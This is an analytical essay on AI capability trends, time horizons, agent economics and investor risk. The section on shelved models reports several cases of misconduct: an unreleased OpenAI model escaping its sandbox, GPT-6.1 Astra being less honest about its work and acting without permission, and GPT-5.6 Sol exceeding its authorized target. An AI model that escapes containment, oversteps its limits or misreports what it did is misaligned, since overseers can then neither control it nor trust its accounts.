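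Nesov also thinks RL could be useful without making models smarter in general. It can teach one skill at a time, and an AI with enough skills might learn to prepare its own training tasks for a new job. That might be enough for investors who care about whether AI can do paid work.

The loss curves of 2026 support Nesov on pretraining, which turned out to have plenty of improvement left, but they don't show who is right about RL. Ord's arithmetic on cost holds however pretraining goes, because any stage of training that grows tenfold soon accounts for most of the cost.

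Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the idea that recent gains came from ever larger spending on inference. A comment under the post proposes testing this by comparing how fast the cost of running the models doubles with how fast the length of task they can complete doubles. Suppose that both double every six months. After a year, the tasks are four times as long and cost four times as much, so an hour's worth of work costs the same as before, and progress of this kind can continue for as long as the work is worth its price. If the cost doubled every three months instead, it would rise sixteenfold in that year and each hour of work would cost four times as much, which would justify Ord's worry.

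### Whether progress sped up after 2024

If RL and longer reasoning had only made up for stalled pretraining, overall progress should have continued at its old pace. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of writing code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, using only earlier models, and checked how well the curves predicted scores over the following six months.

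On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models had jumped ahead and were improving two to three times as fast. Some other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact speed is uncertain.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. This test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at such conditions. It also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes any acceleration hard to detect.

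That exception matters because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and RL works best. Progress in legal advice or management may not have sped up at all. An acceleration limited to checkable work would justify a much lower revenue forecast than a general one, although programming alone is a large market.

Epoch AI's figures for the ECI show the same divide. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, five months before that release, with the growth rate rising by 90%. For time horizons, it finds a 40% rise in the growth rate in October 2024. The scores are too noisy to date a change to the month, but the five-month gap is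 a reason not to attribute all the gains since then to reasoning.

### A jump, a faster trend, or both

A one-time gain raises the score, but progress then returns to its old speed. OpenAI's models from the years when loss was flat give a rough idea of how much of the improvement was of this kind. On the public index, the company rose 14 points in seven months, from 128.8 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 142.7 with o1 that December. Over the next year it gained another 10.6 points, reaching 153.3 with GPT-5.2. The first rise looks like a one-time gain. But 10.6 points a year is still well above the 6 points a year for models that don't reason, and OpenAI achieved it with hardly any improvement in pretraining.

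The faster pace continued into the middle of 2026. The best score rose from 147.1 in April 2025, with o3, to 161.7 a year later, with GPT-5.5 Pro. But pretraining was also improving again for part of that year, so the gain can't be attributed to RL and reasoning alone.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist is more cautious in a late-2026 comment in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled only once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from RL, which Anthropic benefited from later, though many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with AI research. If RL explains both, it would be a mistake to expect the pace to keep doubling every year or two.

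The public scores fit this account fairly well. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It then rose 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, or about 23 points a year. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, so a better base model could have produced much of the speedup, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

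Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight reasoning models comes closest to separating pretraining from everything else. It predicts each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Ivanov finds that, at the same loss, scores rise by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%.

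The estimate covers only 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. The date also stands for everything other than loss that changed, including better RL, longer reasoning and perhaps more practice on benchmark-style questions. If a developer could no longer improve its base model, it would put more effort into these other methods, which might then advance faster than they did in the study or be exhausted sooner.

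The evidence favors a one-time jump followed by a faster trend that has lasted about two years. About half of that trend, at least among open models, seems to depend on better base models. The other half could continue even if pretraining scaling bends, but probably not at full speed for many years, because some of it came from RL budgets growing from almost nothing, which can't happen again. Better RL methods and cheaper inference can offset part of that slowdown, as they apparently did in 2026, but no scaling law predicts how often researchers will find such improvements.

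If pretraining stopped improving and Ivanov's estimate held for everyone, the models would still gain about 7 points a year, slightly more than models without reasoning gain now. Investors who had counted on 13 points a year would wait almost four years for the progress they expected in two.

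## How model capability turns into agent work worth paying for

A gain of 7 or 13 points a year on a capabilities index is valuable to a customer only if it lets an agent finish more jobs. Most paid jobs take many steps, so a small difference in accuracy at each step can determine whether an agent is worth paying for.

### From accuracy per step to length of task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. The chance of finishing n steps is then p<sup>n</sup>, which falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p. On this basis, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in per-step accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks.

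| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would add less than a point to a benchmark score, but the agent could then handle tasks ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success. If the error rate stops falling at 0.5% per step, the longest task the agent can finish half the time stays at about 138 steps.

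Real agents don't fit these assumptions very well, because they notice and fix many of their mistakes. If an agent fixes nine mistakes out of ten, 99% accuracy is effectively 99.9%. METR staff read 63 failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating what had just failed.

A step can also get harder because the task it belongs to is longer. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had two open reasoning models do the same first steps, either as a whole task or as the first half of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did the shared steps less accurately in the longer task. Much of the drop seemed to come from having to search longer lists in the prompt. Multiplying together step accuracies measured on short tasks will therefore tend to overestimate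 how well an agent does on long ones.

### Ord's half-life model

Counting steps is awkward in practice, since nobody agrees on what a step is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person and assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failure in each minute of that time. Its chance of success is then

success = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

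where t is the length of the task in human working time and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would succeed at 71% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about 5 hours, and for 99% to tasks of 14 minutes. A customer who needs near-certainty can use this agent only for very short jobs, even though it can sometimes do two days' work.

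The half-life model overestimates how well agents do on shorter tasks. It implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time, but METR's 2025 paper found it to be only a sixth to a quarter. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would therefore reach 80% on tasks of 2.7 to 4 hours, not 5. If the curve METR fits to its data held up to 99%, the agent would reach that reliability only on tasks of about 2 to 10 minutes, though METR says it can't measure such high success rates with confidence. On very long tasks, the half-life model underestimates success. It gives the same agent a 6% chance of completing a 64-hour task, while a curve like METR's gives 20% to 25%.

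Ord has since changed position and, in a 2026 passage that Zhao quotes, concludes that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao replies that the data can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and half have one of 64 hours. The agent would succeed at 73% of four-hour tasks, 58% of eight-hour tasks and 50% of twelve-hour tasks. It would therefore fail 27% of tasks in the first four hours, 20% of the remaining tasks in the next four and 14% of those still remaining in the four after that, even though the risk is constant within every task.

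If every task had its own constant half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in a row on the same task would be exactly four times shorter than the length at which it succeeds once. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents are thus more consistent on a given task than the half-life model predicts, even after accounting for differences in task difficulty.

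An agent with a 50% success rate is much more useful to customers if it does some jobs reliably than if it has an even chance of failing at every job. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent the same kinds of job every week can find out which ones it does reliably and keep the others for its staff.

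### How METR measures time horizons

METR defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of its tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

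A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR compares agents with someone new to the project, like a freelancer, rather than an employee who already knows the code. It also counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A business might gladly pay for all thousand, so an agent with a short horizon can still earn a lot of money.

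OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about twelve, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

METR's latest update, which Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. An earlier post, *METR time horizons now 10x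 year*, found the same pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

To find where success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Once an agent succeeds at nearly all of them, the 50% point lies beyond the data, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since timing three experts on one 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work.

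Because METR's test has few long tasks, a developer could also raise its score by training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours was based on only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. But METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, and the new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

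The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimated horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so we know the horizons' growth rate much better than their length.

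A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the early growth in horizons was easier than it looked, but it doesn't account for recent growth, which comes from longer tasks.

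### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI has started to publish how often agents complete work its own researchers give them. Its November 18 report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Within that average, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

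These are real tasks that people wanted done, so they are better evidence than a benchmark. But OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes, as it explained in a September report also called *Research acceleration* (2026), and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The report also found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

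Benchmarks suggest that frontier agents can complete week-long tasks half the time, yet OpenAI's agents fail at most tasks of two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply an internal 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

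Part of this gap may come from impossible tasks. METR has seen people complete most of its tasks, but a researcher can ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or leave out information it needs. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it has to succeed at all the others. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks, so the factor of 33 probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies.

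The 46% figure is less sensitive to impossible tasks, and it still implies a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, far short of a work week. Even if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded at only 58% of the rest. I therefore think the main explanation is the messiness of real work, rather than impossible requests alone.

### Tests against an employer's standard

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models, including the newest, real tasks from Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard the organization sets for its employees. None of the six met it, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. The test covered only one small research organization, and work that falls short of the standard may still save an employee time. But a company that wants to replace staff altogether needs models that meet it.

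In software, too, passing a test is different from doing the job. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months* summarizes METR research in which human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the project's conventions. If an agent passes the tests 80% of the time and maintainers accept half of what passes, its real success rate is 40%.

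Agents look better when a person stays involved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot, and its task had a clear measure of success, the running time. Still, the better model made people much more productive at a job it couldn't simply take over, and employers may pay well for that.

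### The cost of a result the customer accepts

Customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, and someone has to check both. If the attempts are independent and checking catches every failure, then

cost per accepted result = (running cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose each attempt costs $20 to run and $30 to check, or $50 in total. An accepted result then costs $100 at a 50% success rate and $62.50 at 80%. For the coding agent, where maintainers reject half of the work that passes, an 80% pass rate would mean $125 per accepted result.

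Switching to a cheaper model that cuts the running cost from $20 to $2 lowers the cost per successful task only from $100 to $64 at a 50% success rate, because the human check still costs $30. Raising the success rate to 80% instead would save about as much. Replacing the human check with an automatic one that costs $1 would save more, lowering the cost to $42. Cheap automatic checking is one reason programming became an early market for agents.

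The formula overstates how well retries work if an agent always fails at certain tasks. Suppose an agent with GPT-5's pattern attempts 300 tasks, of which it always gets 100 right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. One attempt at each costs $15,000 and yields 150 results, or $100 each, which matches the formula. A second attempt at the 150 failures costs $7,500 and yields only 25 more results, at $300 each. After a failure, it is often better to give the task to a person.

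Suppose that the person charges $200. Trying the agent first then costs $50 plus $200 for each failure, which is worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. Applied to OpenAI's success rates, these invented prices give:

| Work | Success rate | Cost per accepted result | Cost if a person takes over after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | $200 | $200 |
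| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% | $109 | $158 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | $63 | $92 |

At these prices, an agent saves more than half the cost of monitoring and nothing on serving code. The real costs surely differ between the two jobs, but the example shows how a single average can hide the difference between a job where agents save money and one where they don't. It also shows why the developers' revenue could grow suddenly. An agent whose success rate at some job rises from 20% to 30% would still look poor on a benchmark, but it would now be worth trying.

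OpenAI's researchers appear to find agents valuable, since the heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But OpenAI values this use at list prices and supplies the computing itself, so an ordinary company might pay far less. Striking cost claims in demonstrations also deserve some suspicion. After Google presented agents that had supposedly built an operating system for $916, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stressed the need for independent evaluation. Judging a running cost requires checking the result and counting the failed attempts.

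### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Software can check the result of a verifiable task, such as a proof or a program. An open-ended task, such as choosing a research direction, needs someone's judgment, and it may take months to find out whether that judgment was good. If they are right, agents could keep improving on benchmarks but remain unable to do much of the paid work that investors hope for.

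Models are weaker at work that software can't easily check. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since it works best where software can check the answer. This fits METR's earlier work, in which agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

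It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. A single round of results from a new test can't show a trend, and the answer also depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose an agent's horizon is 16 hours on checkable work and 1 hour on open-ended work, and both double every 3.6 months. After two doublings, the horizons are 64 hours and 4 hours. The difference has grown from 15 hours to 60, but the ratio is still 16 to 1. Open-ended work is also still about 14 months behind, which an investor willing to wait that long would not consider a large gap.

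METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels, which fits a constant delay. OpenAI's success rate on its researchers' tasks also doubled between March and October, and many of those tasks were messier than benchmark tasks. However, Naam finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend, so the ratio was widening as well. This is the best evidence for a growing gap, though it covers four months at one company and relies on the success rate most sensitive to impossible tasks.

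Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that there is a large gap, but the evidence that it is growing is still weak. Even a constant gap would matter to investors, because open-ended work is usually expensive to check. Agents therefore have to be more reliable at open-ended work before they save any money, and they are currently less reliable at it.

### When a bend would make agents disappoint

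Agent performance depends less on pretraining than the step model might suggest. Suppose errors per step fell in proportion to the loss above its floor. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, ten times more compute would then remove 29% of errors and let agents complete tasks about 41% longer. Horizons have recently grown tenfold in a single year, so most of that growth would have to come from other sources, such as RL, longer reasoning and better recovery from mistakes. A bend in the pretraining scaling law would leave these sources intact.

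Ivanov estimates a bigger role for pretraining, with about half of open-weight models' progress depending on better base models. If time horizons behave like the index Ivanov studied, losing that half would slow their growth from tenfold a year to about threefold, so they would double roughly every seven months instead of every 3.6. METR originally measured that pace for models up to early 2025, and few people considered it disappointing at the time.

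But the delay could be costly for a business that needs reliability. To succeed at 99% of eight-hour tasks, an agent would need a half-life of about 550 hours, nearly 14 times a 40-hour work week. Agents would get there in about 14 months at the current pace and about 27 at the slower one. Both estimates are probably too short, because measured success at the reliable end falls off faster than the half-life model predicts. A neocloud that borrowed based on the 14-month estimate would have to pay about another year's interest if progress followed the slower pace.

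A bend in the scaling laws would make little difference to work that agents already do at a profit. An agent that monitors training runs at $63 a result wouldn't become more expensive if the next model were late, and it could become cheaper if inference prices fell. The same goes for large numbers of short tasks that software can check. If the loans and share prices depended only on this kind of work, claim 1 could be true without implying claim 2.

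The main risk is in valuations that depend on agents working for days without supervision on jobs that only an expert can judge. Those agents must handle longer tasks, be more reliable and cost less to check, all at the same time, and any slowdown in progress delays when they become profitable. They could also disappoint even if the scaling laws hold, if developers keep improving them mainly at tasks that a program can grade.

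## What a capability ceiling would look like in practice

A capability ceiling is a level beyond which more scaling adds little useful ability. If models hit one, investors would never get agents that can do a week of expert work unsupervised, whereas slower progress would only delay those agents. For a ceiling to occur, the pretraining law would have to bend, and RL, longer reasoning and better algorithms would all have to stop helping too.

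A plateau at one company is weak evidence of a ceiling, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years and then fell again. Stronger evidence would be several developers adding compute without improving on tests that still contain many unsolved tasks. The plateau would also have to last more than a few months. The best score on the ECI has been rising by about 14 points a year, so three months without progress would leave it 3.5 points below trend. That is roughly the width of the error range for a single model, so the pause could easily be noise. After six months the gap would be 7 points, which is much harder to dismiss.

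### Telling a ceiling from its look-alikes

Progress can also seem to stop when a benchmark has no hard questions left, a developer is holding back its new model, companies are slow to use the models they have, or a developer lacks the chips to serve its customers. The table lists the signs to expect in each case.

| | Loss | Agent tests | Prices | Usage | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | Flat, or falling without better products | Flat at every developer, with many tasks unsolved | Falling as competitors catch up | Still growing at first | Slowing as prices fall |
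| Saturated benchmark | Falling | Near 100% on old tests, rising on harder ones | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Withheld release | Falling on internal models | Flat in public, rising inside the company | Little change | Growing on older models | Slowing, or moving to competitors |
| Slow adoption | Falling | Rising | Discounts to attract customers | Below forecast | Below forecast |
| Too few chips to serve users | Falling | Rising | High, with tight usage limits | Held down by capacity | Held down by capacity |

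Usage and revenue are poor early signs of a ceiling, because both could grow for years after models stop improving. Prices help distinguish a ceiling from a chip shortage, because a ceiling should push prices down, while a shortage keeps them high.

Benchmark saturation is already common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in September 2026, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning. If the next model makes half as many mistakes on that FrontierMath tier, its score will rise by only one point and the chart will look flat. Progress would be easier to see on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

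Astra also provided an example of a chip shortage. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a week after Astra launched, OpenAI stopped selling new $200-a-month subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. OpenAI had closed sign-ups for its $20 plan for the same reason in November 2023, and between 2023 and 2025 it expanded its computing capacity from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. The number of new $200 subscribers that week, viewed alone, would have looked like a collapse in demand.

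### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after Sam Altman had promoted it for months. Reviews were mixed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, described users posting "the usual ridiculous errors" within hours. On the prediction market Polymarket, the probability that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% that evening. Within weeks, the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

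GPT-5 improved only a little on its predecessor. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) gave it the highest score yet on its index, 68, but said the gain over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 or from GPT-4o to o1. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored about 3 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That is about 9 points a year, below the usual 14, though the error range on o3's score is as large as the gain.

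Many people compared GPT-5 with GPT-4 and forgot how many models had come out in between. GPT-4 had followed GPT-3 after 34 months, and users saw most of the improvement at once. By the time GPT-5 came out, at least 136 newer models outperformed GPT-4 on the measure used in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time.

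GPT-5 was not much of a test of scaling either. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Altman, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, blamed a shortage of chips. By his account, OpenAI could have built another giant model but would have had to turn away many users, so it made one that was cheap to run. Mowshowitz adds that use of OpenAI's models rose after the release. In the table's terms, GPT-5 looks like the result of a chip shortage and a pause in pretraining.

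Three months later, coding agents improved sharply. The software developer Simon Willison has collected programmers' accounts of the change, and most of them date it to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". These accounts come from enthusiasts, but agents' measured time horizons also rose over the same period.

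Marcus was right that GPT-5 fell short of what OpenAI had led people to expect, and investors who had paid for a leap as large as the one to GPT-4 had reason to be unhappy. But anyone who sold in August in the belief that AI had reached its ceiling would have been proved wrong about that ceiling by Christmas.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026, several delays at OpenAI could have been mistaken for signs of a capability ceiling. In June, the US government asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In August, OpenAI paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI said that the pause lasted two weeks, but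 that it held back some larger reinforcement learning runs until it had stricter safety requirements in place, and restarted a large one on August 28.

GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the new model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

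OpenAI's next release made it much less likely that the company had been blaming safety for a weak model, because it could evidently still improve its models. GPT-6.2 Astra, launched seven weeks later, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

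Still, a lasting alignment problem would cost investors about as much as a capability ceiling. Companies won't give an agent access to their systems if it exceeds its instructions and then conceals what it did. Good behavior also doesn't reliably improve from one model to the next. In a test OpenAI built for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond it 48% of the time. But the version after Astra was worse at staying within its task.

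If developers had to shelve one model after another because of alignment problems, customers would be stuck with the old ones and revenue from new kinds of work would not appear. Unlike under a true ceiling, though, the companies would still be developing more capable models internally, and solving the alignment problem could let them release several generations of progress at once.

### What companies have earned from AI so far

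Slow adoption is hard to rule out because evidence on companies' returns from AI is poor. The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. The number spread widely in August 2025, when many people were already disappointed with GPT-5.

The 95% is the share of organizations that had not put a specialized AI tool into use with a marked and lasting benefit, not the share of projects that failed. The report found that 60% of organizations had evaluated such a tool, but 80% had never run a pilot. Of the 20% that had, one in four succeeded. General chatbots did better, with 50% of organizations running a pilot and 40% putting them into use. The sample was small, with interviews at 52 organizations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders, and the report looked for returns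 about six months after a pilot, which is too early for many business projects.

In a widely cited forecast from June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. Gartner made the forecast before coding agents improved that November, and its deadline is still a year away.

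A cancellation rate is also a poor measure of returns. Suppose a company starts ten projects budgeted at $100,000 each and cancels four after spending half their budgets. It spends $800,000 in total, so it breaks even if the other six bring in about $133,000 each, or if one of them brings in $800,000 by itself.

Studies of company accounts and work records are more useful. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, cites a comparison of EU and US companies from 2019 to 2024, which found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4%. The gains were mostly at large companies and came through capital deepening (more equipment and software per worker), so some of the extra output had to pay for that investment. Another study in the review, by Chen and Stratton (2026), used records of 200 million work events to follow companies that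 adopted the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. It found moderate productivity gains and no loss of quality.

Results among the largest American companies are less encouraging. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. Revenue per employee is a crude measure, because it would not improve if a company used AI only to cut non-labor costs.

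All three studies mostly cover years before agents could do much, so they are good evidence that companies were slow to benefit from the AI of 2024 but weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Willison mentions reports of companies surprised by the size of their AI bills, which suggests that staff now use these tools heavily. Those bills don't show whether the work was worth the money, and nobody has yet published a broad study of returns that covers the past year.

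### If the best models stopped improving in December 2026

Even if no developer ever makes a model more capable than today's best, researchers can still make equally capable models cheaper to run, and customers can still learn to use them better.

Adoption would probably keep growing for years. According to *From the firm- to the application-level*, only 11% of S&P 500 companies had deeply integrated AI into their business processes in a study that ran to 2025. Companies that have barely started can keep finding uses for today's models, and a freeze in capabilities might speed up adoption at some of them because they would have no reason to wait for the next version.

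The tools around the models would improve too. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a coding agent to speed up one of the company's software libraries. The agent ran about 120 experiments and made the library 53% faster on its benchmark. Willison points out that this depended on the library's 974 automated tests, which let the agent check each change. Other companies could write such tests for their own work to reduce the work of checking, without a better model.

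Inference would also get cheaper, because small models tend to catch up with large ones. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. On another test, it beat GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI made these comparisons itself and chose which tests to report, and the gap between small and large models may be wider on unfamiliar work.

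Competitors would then catch up. Ivanov found that the best open-weight models improve by 13.3 points a year. At that pace, a model 7 points behind the frontier would reach it in a little over six months if the frontier stopped advancing. Its progress might slow as it approached the same ceiling, but it could take customers from the leaders without matching them exactly. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, so no developer could charge much more than the cost of running one.

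That might affect a developer's accounts as follows. The first price is what OpenAI charges for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, and the other figures are invented.

| | Before the freeze | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 billion | 400 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $40 | $8 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $10 | $4 |
| Revenue | $4.0 million | $3.2 million |
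| Revenue minus serving costs | $3.0 million | $1.6 million |

Customers get four times as much from the model and pay a fifth less in total. The developer has a little over half as much left as before to pay for research, training and everything else.

Users could gain even more than the table implies, because the price of AI work can be far below its value. The writer Paul Ford described converting a friend's large data set with Claude on a $200-a-month plan, a job for which his former software company would have charged $350,000 in 2021. The company's price included project management and testing, which Ford's weekend version presumably lacked, and most jobs won't offer savings this large. But the example shows that AI work can be valuable to a customer while bringing the AI's developer very little revenue.

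Prices might not fall as far if today's are too low to last. A developer that now sells below its full cost, hoping for a better model and higher prices later, would have to charge more once it lost that hope. Some competitors would probably fail, which would make it easier for the survivors to raise prices, though open-weight models would limit those increases.

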